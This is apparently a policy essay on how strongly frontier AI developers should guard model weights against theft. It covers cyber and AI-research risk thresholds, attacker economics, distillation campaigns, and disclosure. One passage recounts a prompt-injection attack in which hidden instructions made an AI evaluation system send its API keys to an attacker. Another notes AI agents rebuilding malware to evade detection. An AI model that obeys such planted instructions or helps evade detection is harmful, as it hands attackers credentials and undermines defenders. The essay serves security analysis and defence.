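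The harm from a hacking model may also shrink during that time. If Project Glasswing's partners use Mythos to fix the flaws it finds, a thief who steals the same model six months later will find fewer of them. A population can't remove its vulnerability to a new virus this way, so a long head start in biology is likely to remain more dangerous.

### Cyber thresholds in the developers' frameworks

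Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover the two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though the policy did not require it to. Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main list, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The omission has had little effect on weight security so far because Anthropic's strongest models already have ASL-3 protection under CB-1. A cyber threshold would change their protection only if it required more than ASL-3.

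Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, but it treats cyberattacks as a misuse risk, for which it recommends level 2+. Even a model past the threshold would therefore not need state-level protection under the framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires a matching standard of security controls. Critical includes models that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When it slowed the release of Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. The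 framework doesn't translate either standard into RAND's levels, so it doesn't settle whether Critical cyber ability calls for SL4, SL5 or something else.

### Whether a more dangerous model needs a stronger defence

A more dangerous model needs protection from stronger thieves only if the added danger comes from an ability those thieves lack. An ability that makes unskilled people competent mostly benefits weak attackers, who can steal only poorly protected weights. Strong attackers also benefit when a model can do things that the best experts can't.

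Suppose a criminal group and a state each try once to steal a model. The group's chance of success is 0.2 at SL2, 0.01 at SL3 and 0.001 at SL4. The state's is 0.8 at SL2, 0.4 at SL3 and 0.05 at SL4. These probabilities are invented, as are the harm figures in the table, which include only the harm the theft adds to what each thief could already do.

| The model helps with | Harm if the group steals it | Harm if the state steals it | Harm prevented by moving from SL2 to SL3 | Harm prevented by moving from SL3 to SL4 |
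|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Hacking | 10 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| New weapons | 1 | 20 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

SL3 removes most of the danger from the known-weapons model, and SL4 adds little. Moving the new-weapons model from SL3 to SL4 prevents nearly as much harm as moving it to SL3 did. The added benefit of SL4 for the hacking model falls between these two. If both harm figures for the known-weapons model were doubled, it would be more dangerous overall than the hacking model, but moving it from SL3 to SL4 would still prevent only 0.32 units of harm.

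The calculation assumes that whoever steals a model keeps it, but a state could lose a stolen model, as states have sometimes lost their hacking tools. Nolan recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. Attackers later used some of that code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history.

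If one state theft in ten ended with the criminal group also getting the model, moving from SL3 to SL4 would prevent 0.51 units of harm for known weapons instead of 0.16, and about 1.5 for hacking instead of 1.1. The figure for new weapons would hardly change. The possibility of leaks therefore strengthens the case for state-level protection most, proportionally, for known weapons, where the case is otherwise weakest. The size of this effect depends on how often states lose what they steal, and a few famous cases are not enough to estimate that.

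## Automated AI research as a reason for state-level protection

A model that can do AI research is worth more to a state than to a criminal group. Developing new models takes a data centre, engineers and a great deal of money, and a group without them can't run the experiments. A state that has all three but trails the leader in AI lacks little except the model. If it stole one, it could use it to build better ones. The SL5 Task Force designed its standard mainly for models that can do AI research.

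### How the harm compounds

A stolen model usually loses its value as the thief's own research catches up. If a state twelve months behind the leader steals an ordinary model, its own research reaches the same level a year later, and the stolen copy then gives it no further advantage.

If the stolen model also doubles the pace of research, the state reaches that level in six months. A year after the theft it is twelve months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and after two years it is twenty-four months ahead. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the speed-up.

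| Effect of the stolen model on the pace of the thief's research | Progress gained after one year | Progress gained after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 0 months |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.6 times as fast | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 24 months |

These figures are based on a constant speed-up. If the state used the first year's progress to build a model that quadrupled the pace in the second year, it would be forty-eight months ahead after two years.

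The theft immediately ends the leader's advantage in available models, but the thief's own research is still a year behind. If both sides then work at double pace, the research gap stays at twelve months. Without the theft, it would have grown to twenty-four months within a year.

Catch-up time is therefore a poor guide to how long the harm lasts. In the earlier example, the higher level of security was worth only 1.05*h* a year against an attacker six months behind, about half its cost. If a stolen research model kept that attacker ahead of its own schedule for two years, the same formula would give 4.2*h*, more than twice the cost.

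Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a scenario in which an authoritarian government builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI, which grows into a major advantage in science and technology, and then in warfare and surveillance of its citizens. Anthropic also worries that models with dangerous goals might carry out the research, and that extreme acceleration would bring on many other risks at once. Neither of these risks requires theft, and in 2025 Anthropic said that the threats behind its lower research threshold generally did not depend on it. The case for state-level security therefore rests on only some of the dangers of automated research.

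### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under the May 2025 version, a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic then required its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. A model reached the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. This required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meaning protection against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need something stronger.

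Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to test for the thresholds directly.

The rewritten policy of 2026 has a single threshold, which a model can cross in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate, so that two years of progress happen in one. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to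 even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling each researcher's output. A laboratory whose staff write code twice as fast still has to wait for its experiments to finish, and it may already have made the easiest improvements.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This exclusion is sensible for defining the start of runaway self-improvement, but less suited to deciding how well to guard the weights. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, a model that keeps it level is doubling the pace of research. A thief might get a similar speedup from the model, even though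 no threshold had been crossed.

For a model past the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that theft would not make anyone, including teams backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. That level seems low for the aim, because SL4 is meant to defend against a state's standard operations, and a state could easily rank a model that would speed up its whole AI programme among the few top-priority targets that call for SL5. Anthropic allows for this possibility because, as with CB-2, it adjusts the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers.

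Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security research projects on unusual ways to protect weights against the world's best-resourced attackers. It doesn't promise to reach SL4. The projects might eventually produce something stronger than SL4, but Anthropic could complete them without having that protection in place.

### The rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends SL3 for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

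OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

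| Developer and version | What the model can do or has done | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automates entry-level remote research | ASL-3, mainly against attackers other than states |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatically speeds up growth in effective compute | At least ASL-4, against states |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the rate of progress | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation |
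| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3, as a recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Can automate any team working on AI, at similar cost | SL4, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps each researcher as much as a capable engineer would | OpenAI's High security standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Superhuman research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate controls |

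If a model had doubled the pace of AI progress but could not yet replace a whole team, Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4 and Google DeepMind SL3, while OpenAI would probably place it at High, since its Critical level requires roughly a fivefold speed-up. The calculation above supports Anthropic's choice, at least against a thief with plenty of computing power. A doubled pace would give such a thief an extra year of progress every year, so theft could do lasting harm even without full automation.

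### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding once took half of a project's time, making it eight times faster would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in coding alone could more than double the project's speed.

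Further gains have to come from other parts of the work, such as deciding what to try and working out why something failed. Anthropic's CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Some of Anthropic's engineers already believed that models could replace junior employees within several months, a capability close to the old AI R&D-4 threshold.

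According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. An outside estimate followed in November, when METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

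The estimate has a wide margin of error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

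METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the central figure, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times its earlier rate, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.6. A thief would gain only the speed-up from AI, and only with resources like Anthropic's. According to the table of speed-ups, that still adds about seven months of progress in the first year.

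### Whether an explosion follows

Anthropic's most serious scenario goes far beyond a doubling. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, automated research would accelerate itself until effective compute grew by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the ordinary rate of ninefold a year, which Anthropic uses as an example, that growth would take roughly three to ten years. A developer with a six-month lead at the faster pace could be several years ahead by ordinary standards, and a well-equipped rival could follow by stealing one model.

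People disagree about how likely this is, and Anthropic says in the August report that it has no internal consensus on a specific likelihood. It calls impacts as large as those it describes at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do in research. Mowshowitz objects that a transformative impact would then be certain, though it might be good on balance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark's estimate is not a forecast of an explosion, since a model could train its successor without one following.

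The main uncertainty is what will limit research once human labour no longer does. If AI systems supply almost unlimited skilled labour but experiments still need scarce chips, the pace of progress may increase a few times over and then level off. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence against an imminent halt in acceleration, but a year is too short to show whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. Progress in other fields might also lag. One person Anthropic interviewed thought AI had made robotics research only about 10% faster.

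Developers can make a security decision before this debate is settled. In the earlier worked example, a developer had to be at least 63% sure that its model was dangerous before the higher level of security was worth the cost. If the developer were only 20% sure, the higher level would still be worth the cost if the harm were a little over three times as great as the example assumed. That is a modest assumption for a theft that might shift the balance of power between countries.

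### Computing power as a limit on thieves

The calculation of compounding harm uses the same speed-up for the thief and the leader, which is realistic only if they have similar computing power. A research model needs chips to run and more chips for the experiments it proposes. Once AI supplies most of the skilled labour, the supply of chips is likely to limit the speed of research. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would then soon fall behind again, even with an identical model at the start.

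Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite roughly fivefold annual growth in the computing power used for leading training runs. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the leader's chips has the computing power the leader had about seventeen months ago. The stolen model might help the state use its chips better. If it doubled what the state learned from each experiment, for instance, the state could learn as much as it otherwise would with a fifth of the leader's chips. But the leader has the same model and can use it to make the same kind of gains.

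This limit means that most governments are not dangerous thieves, and that criminal groups are dangerous only if they sell the model. A state with many chips but few first-rate AI researchers is still dangerous, and the theft is especially useful to it because the model supplies the labour it is short of. A developer deciding whether a research model needs SL4 therefore has to estimate how much computing power the plausible thieves control, which tests of the model will not reveal.

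### Research methods as a rival target

A thief might gain more by stealing the methods behind a model than by stealing the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and argue that some may be worth more than any single model, because their holder can apply them to successive generations. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

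Better methods also make up for a shortage of chips. They have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, so two years of improvement would nearly offset a tenfold shortage. As a rough example, public reports suggest that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the $5.6 million it reported for the final training run excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

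RAND created separate insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, because the defences for weights do not work as well for insights. A developer can confine weights to a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, meetings and people's memories, and some of the most important are short enough to explain in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They considered theft through personal contact highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

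The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that no one person has all of it. ISL4 requires encrypted barriers between projects, strict rules on foreign travel and screening of people leaving secure rooms. ISL5 adds a ban on remote work, living quarters on site, and a rule that nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules could slow the research they protect. RAND's experts mostly agreed that defending against states would require strong and costly measures, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

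Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. For a research model, this would let a well-equipped state steal the methods and train a similar model itself. That possibility weakens the case for SL4 but doesn't remove it. Training takes months, and the state loses more ground each month when the leader is moving at double speed. A state also needs fewer chips to run a stolen model than to train one from a stolen recipe. And because an attacker can learn some of the methods from the weights, protecting insights requires protecting the weights too.

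Automation could make the methods easier to steal. Anthropic plans to gather records of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage and other misconduct. This should make it harder for an insider to go unnoticed. But the archive would combine much of the information that compartmentalisation is meant to separate, so a thief who copied it might learn more than any employee knows. It would need at least as much protection as the weights.

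### A warning that may come too late

Anthropic treats a doubled rate of progress as a potential early warning because it considers the explosion that might follow the greater danger. The events of 2026 show how slowly such a warning can arrive. The public version of the August report, which covered models as of 15 July, stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two "plausible", although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

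In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after the date the report covered. In METR's data, the faster trend began in October 2025, nine months before that date. Some delay is unavoidable because distinguishing a new trend from a good quarter takes time, and a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure has passed two.

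If a developer starts security work only at the threshold, when the pace of AI progress has doubled, the 24 months it spends building defences would see four years of progress at the earlier pace. The six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for activating prepared defences would see one year of such progress. Both figures would be larger if the pace kept rising. A doubling might therefore serve as the signal to activate protection that is nearly ready, but it comes too late to be the signal to start building.

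Anthropic's definition partly allows for this, since a developer can cross the threshold by either expecting or observing a doubling. Expecting one requires evidence that changes before the overall rate does, and METR asked Anthropic in its spring review to report more such indicators. Tests of research skill such as CoBench are the obvious candidates, because their scores could rise well before faster research shows up in finished models. A company could begin the slow construction work at a score far below the one it associates with replacing its staff.

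## How attackers' interest grows with a model's value

The earlier worked example assumed a fixed chance of 0.5 a year that somebody would try to steal the weights. In reality, whether an attacker tries depends on what it expects to gain. A better model is worth more to a thief, so more attackers find an attempt worthwhile, and each can justify spending more on it. Controls that were adequate for one model may therefore fail to protect its successor, even if nobody has weakened them.

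### The attacker's calculation

Suppose an attempt to steal a model's weights costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. An attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds will, on average, make two attempts and spend $20 million, so the defences deter only attackers that value the weights below $20 million. This break-even value is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so doubling the cost or halving the chance would raise it to $40 million.

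The same weights are worth different amounts to different attackers. A company or state that would otherwise train an equally capable model saves the training cost, which for a leading model is far above the break-even value. A criminal group that can't run the model at scale values it at whatever a buyer would pay. If a government values one model at $15 million and its successor at $45 million, the same defences deter it from stealing the first but not the second.

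Attackers may also fear punishment. If an attacker expects a 30% chance of being caught and would pay $20 million to avoid the consequences, that risk adds $6 million to the cost of each attempt. The total is then $16 million, which raises the break-even value to $32 million. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, this part of the cost is falling.

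Real attackers can also choose how much to spend. Suppose an attacker that spends *x* succeeds with probability *x* / (*x* + *k*), where *k* is the amount that gives an even chance. A higher *k* means stronger defences. An attacker that values the weights at *V* does best by spending √(*kV*) − *k*, which gives it a 1 − √(*k*/*V*) chance of success. If *V* is no more than *k*, it does best not to try. The table shows examples, with amounts in millions of dollars.

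| Value of the weights to the attacker | Spending that would give an even chance | What the attacker spends | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 160 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 160 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 160 | 5 | 23 | 82% |

When the weights become four times as valuable, the attacker's chance of success against unchanged defences rises from 50% to 75%. To bring it back to 50%, the developer has to make its defences four times as expensive to overcome. The last row shows what happens if better tools also halve the cost of attacking. The formula is invented, but whenever spending more improves the attacker's chance, more valuable weights justify more spending.

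A state may be limited more by how many of its best people it can assign than by money. If so, a rise in a model's value matters most when it makes the model one of the state's few top-priority targets. For those targets, RAND's spending ceiling for a single operation is $1 billion instead of $10 million.

A model becomes less valuable to thieves as other models catch up with it, but by then its developer usually has a better one. A developer's exposure to theft therefore follows the value of its best current model, released or not.

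### How AI changes the cost of attacking

An attacker needs both the means to steal a model and the will, which depends on the model's value. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, because a small state may badly want the weights but have no way to get them, while a leading cyber power may be able to take them but prefer to spend its effort elsewhere.

AI tools mainly improve attackers' means. If $8 million of the $10 million pays for skilled staff, and AI does three-quarters of their work at negligible cost, an attempt costs $4 million and the break-even value falls from $20 million to $8 million. But if the automated attack succeeds only a quarter of the time, the break-even value falls only to $16 million.

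Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes two groups that used Claude to reduce the work their attacks required. One was a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to write new ones. Automation could make that delay much shorter.

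The other group, which was Chinese-speaking and included two undergraduates, ran automated searches for unknown software flaws, or zero-days. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. Many may be false leads, but the group also confirmed, in its own laboratory, several flaws in a major security product. If students can find zero-days this way, an attacker doesn't need a criminal syndicate's budget to get them.

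CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes a more limited change. Its 2026 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, covers programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA finds that these programs make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. On this view, a company that already patches its software promptly and limits access faces more attempts of a familiar kind, any of which may succeed.

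### The breaches of American agencies

Artex, one of the programs CISA names, was released by a Chinese engineer in the summer of 2026 for cyber defence, and hackers then adapted it. On 4 December, *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used it to break into American government systems. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), these included an unclassified tool that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, an FBI crime database, and the Agriculture Department's network. How serious the breaches were is unclear, and no agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that Beijing opposes disinformation and the use of cybersecurity to smear China.

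The hackers targeted government systems, not model weights, outputs or access to a restricted model, so these attacks are evidence of what the hackers are able to do. The security firm CrowdStrike had earlier counted more than 200 organisations that a China-connected group had attacked with Artex. IANS lists foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American semiconductor firms among them, but no AI developers.

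Constantin (2026) explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that Artex also has no AI model of its own and relies on outside models. It typically tries many attacks on known flaws that the target has not patched. Hackers can therefore automate much of their work without stealing a leading model, which makes it easier to attempt to steal the weights but also reduces what a stolen model would add to their abilities.

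It is less clear how well such tools would work for stealing weights. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said that attackers who use them gain speed but lose stealth and depth. That suits weight theft poorly, because the thief has to get deep inside a network and then copy terabytes out of it. A hurried attack would also produce sudden bursts of activity, which CISA advises defenders to watch for.

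Other reports suggest that AI can also help attackers avoid notice. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can move quickly and still blend in, although the tools leave recognisable traces. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google found that Chinese hackers were running AI inside networks they had entered, which helped them stay hidden. A patient state could run AI inside a breached network in this way and keep noisier tools for easier targets.

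### Distillation as a substitute for theft

The best-documented campaigns against leading models took the models' outputs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The companies allegedly took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that it greatly shortened development time and reduced training costs.

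At least one detail in the advisory is doubtful, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The main accusation does not depend on this date, and Anthropic's own records support the accusation. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba and more than 23 million it attributed to Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

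The companies put considerable ingenuity into these campaigns. Claude's written reasoning is especially useful for training another model, so Anthropic hides the full text from customers. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the hidden text, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. This is strong evidence that the companies value what is inside the models and will use fraud to get it.

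It is weaker evidence that they would steal weights. Breaking a supplier's terms of use is much less risky than breaking into its data centre, and a company that does the first may be unwilling or unable to do the second. The agencies judge only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them. Still, a government that knows how much its companies depend on American models has a reason to order its own hackers to steal the weights.

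Distillation may also make theft unnecessary. Suppose a company values a model's weights at $100 million and can get 80% of that value through distillation. Stealing the weights would then add only $20 million, the break-even value in the first example. If the developer blocks most distillation, so that the company gets only 30% of the value, theft would add $70 million and be well worth attempting.

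The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they receive, so that those answers are less useful for training. This is sensible, but a developer that does it successfully should also protect its weights better.

Distillation cannot replace theft for a model that outsiders cannot use. The American agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which is available to the general public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not. A rival has no outputs to copy from an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2, so it would have to steal the weights, get access from someone inside, or wait. Distillation may have reduced the demand for theft, but that possibility is least reassuring for the unreleased models that developers most want to protect.

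### The search for an unreleased Claude model

In 2026, one criminal sought access to an unreleased model rather than its weights. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-50020 and describes them as a Russian speaker who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those attacks, they took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

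The attacker then turned to the AI industry, first targeting a company that supplies services to AI users and had an automated system for evaluating AI software. The attacker hid instructions in material that the system processed, which caused it to send the attacker the credentials it held. These included API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's AI models and bill the key's owner. The attacker used the stolen keys to continue the attack at the victim's expense.

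Within about four days, the attacker tried similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies. The stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and none worked. The attacker did not breach Anthropic's own systems. Even a working key would only have let the attacker send requests to the model, and Anthropic could have cancelled the key.

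The case shows how easily an attacker can repeat an attempt once part of the work is automated. If each of thirty independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 45%. Many of the thirty companies probably had no access to an unreleased model, so the real chance was lower. Contractors had already obtained a working key to Mythos Preview without such an effort, which suggests that outside firms can be the easiest way to get access.

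The case is evidence of criminals' interest in new models, but it involves only one criminal. It also shows that criminals can be interested in a model without wanting its weights. Resellers in an established market for stolen access sell cheap use of Claude through other people's keys, and some of the same kinds of reseller supply the distillation campaigns. No comparable market for stolen weights is publicly known. A criminal who stole a leading model's weights would have to find a buyer with a data centre, probably a state or a large company.

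### What officials think the models are worth

Governments have begun to describe leading models as strategically important. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. He was concerned that such models could find large numbers of flaws and threaten Chinese infrastructure, though he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

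Chen's remarks show how the ministry publicly judges the models' abilities, but they are not direct evidence of plans to obtain the weights, the outputs or access. The ministry directs much of China's intelligence work, so its opinion of a target's value matters more than a commentator's would. A state that fears Mythos also has a defensive reason to want a copy, since it could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. But issuing a public warning takes little effort, and Chen used the same article to criticise foreign export controls and closed models, so he might have written much the same thing even if his ministry had no interest in theft.

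American officials also indicated the models' value in December. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

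Two days before the statement, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are themselves impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the officials meant this work or other discoveries. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

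An intelligence agency might value a codebreaking model unusually highly. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and an agency with years of stored messages could use the model on them at once. Better encryption would protect new messages but not those already recorded, so the model would still be useful for reading the old ones. Its value for ordinary hacking, however, falls as software makers fix the flaws it can find.

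But an agency that wanted a particular codebreaking method would do better to steal a description of it, which might fit in a short document. The weights are worth stealing for the further discoveries the model might make. None of the public statements mention an attempt to steal the weights or such a description.

### Thefts that nobody reports

None of this evidence documents an attempt to copy a leading model's weights. Distillation may be good enough for now, the developers' defences may be deterring thieves, or states may already have stolen weights without anyone finding out or saying so.

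The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model. If such a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of any report should lower their estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 10% chance, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

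The lower figure is more realistic for the strongest state operations, which rarely become public. A state that kept a stolen model for its own staff would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Criminals usually make money by selling what they steal or threatening to publish it, so their thefts are harder to hide. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not taken the weights of a recent leading model, but very weak evidence that states have not.

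Developers also learn more about some attackers than others. Distillation goes through a developer's own servers and leaves millions of exchanges that the developer can examine. Anthropic's threat report covers people who tried to use Claude for malicious purposes, but a state planning to steal Claude's weights would have good reason not to ask Claude for help. Public reports will therefore tend to overstate the share of attackers who want outputs and access, and understate the share who want weights.

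A developer should estimate the threat from states mainly from what they would gain and what they are able to do, because the record of known attacks contains so little information. This lack of information doesn't justify assuming that a theft has happened.

### Whether warnings attract thieves

A developer that announces a model's dangerous abilities also tells thieves what the model is worth. Suppose a state thinks an unreleased model has a 20% chance of being worth $100 million to it and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. The model's expected value is $20 million, which is just enough for an attempt to steal it to break even. If the announcement raises the 20% chance to 90%, the expected value rises to $90 million and an attempt is clearly worthwhile.

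Chen named Mythos five months after Anthropic publicised the model's hacking skills, which fits this account, but he may have been responding to the skills themselves. An announcement matters less for a model on public sale, because any intelligence service can test it. For an internal model, outsiders may have no other good source of information about its abilities. Even then, secrecy helps only for a limited time if employees talk or the developer soon releases the model. If a state would have learned of the model's abilities three months later, the announcement gives it three more months in which it has reason to attack.

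Keeping a model's dangerous capabilities secret also prevents the people at risk from preparing. Software companies could not have used Mythos to fix their own flaws without learning what it could do, and owners of sensitive data need a reason to replace working encryption. Regulators and outside researchers cannot judge whether a model is protected well enough if they don't know that it is dangerous.

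The officials who issued the December statement disclosed that the companies had made important discoveries but, to limit what they revealed, did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that this left the public and the security community to work from fragments of information that might be wrong. It also did little to hide the models' value, since a foreign intelligence service could still learn from the statement that American developers had models capable of significant cryptographic research, and there are only a few such developers, all well known.

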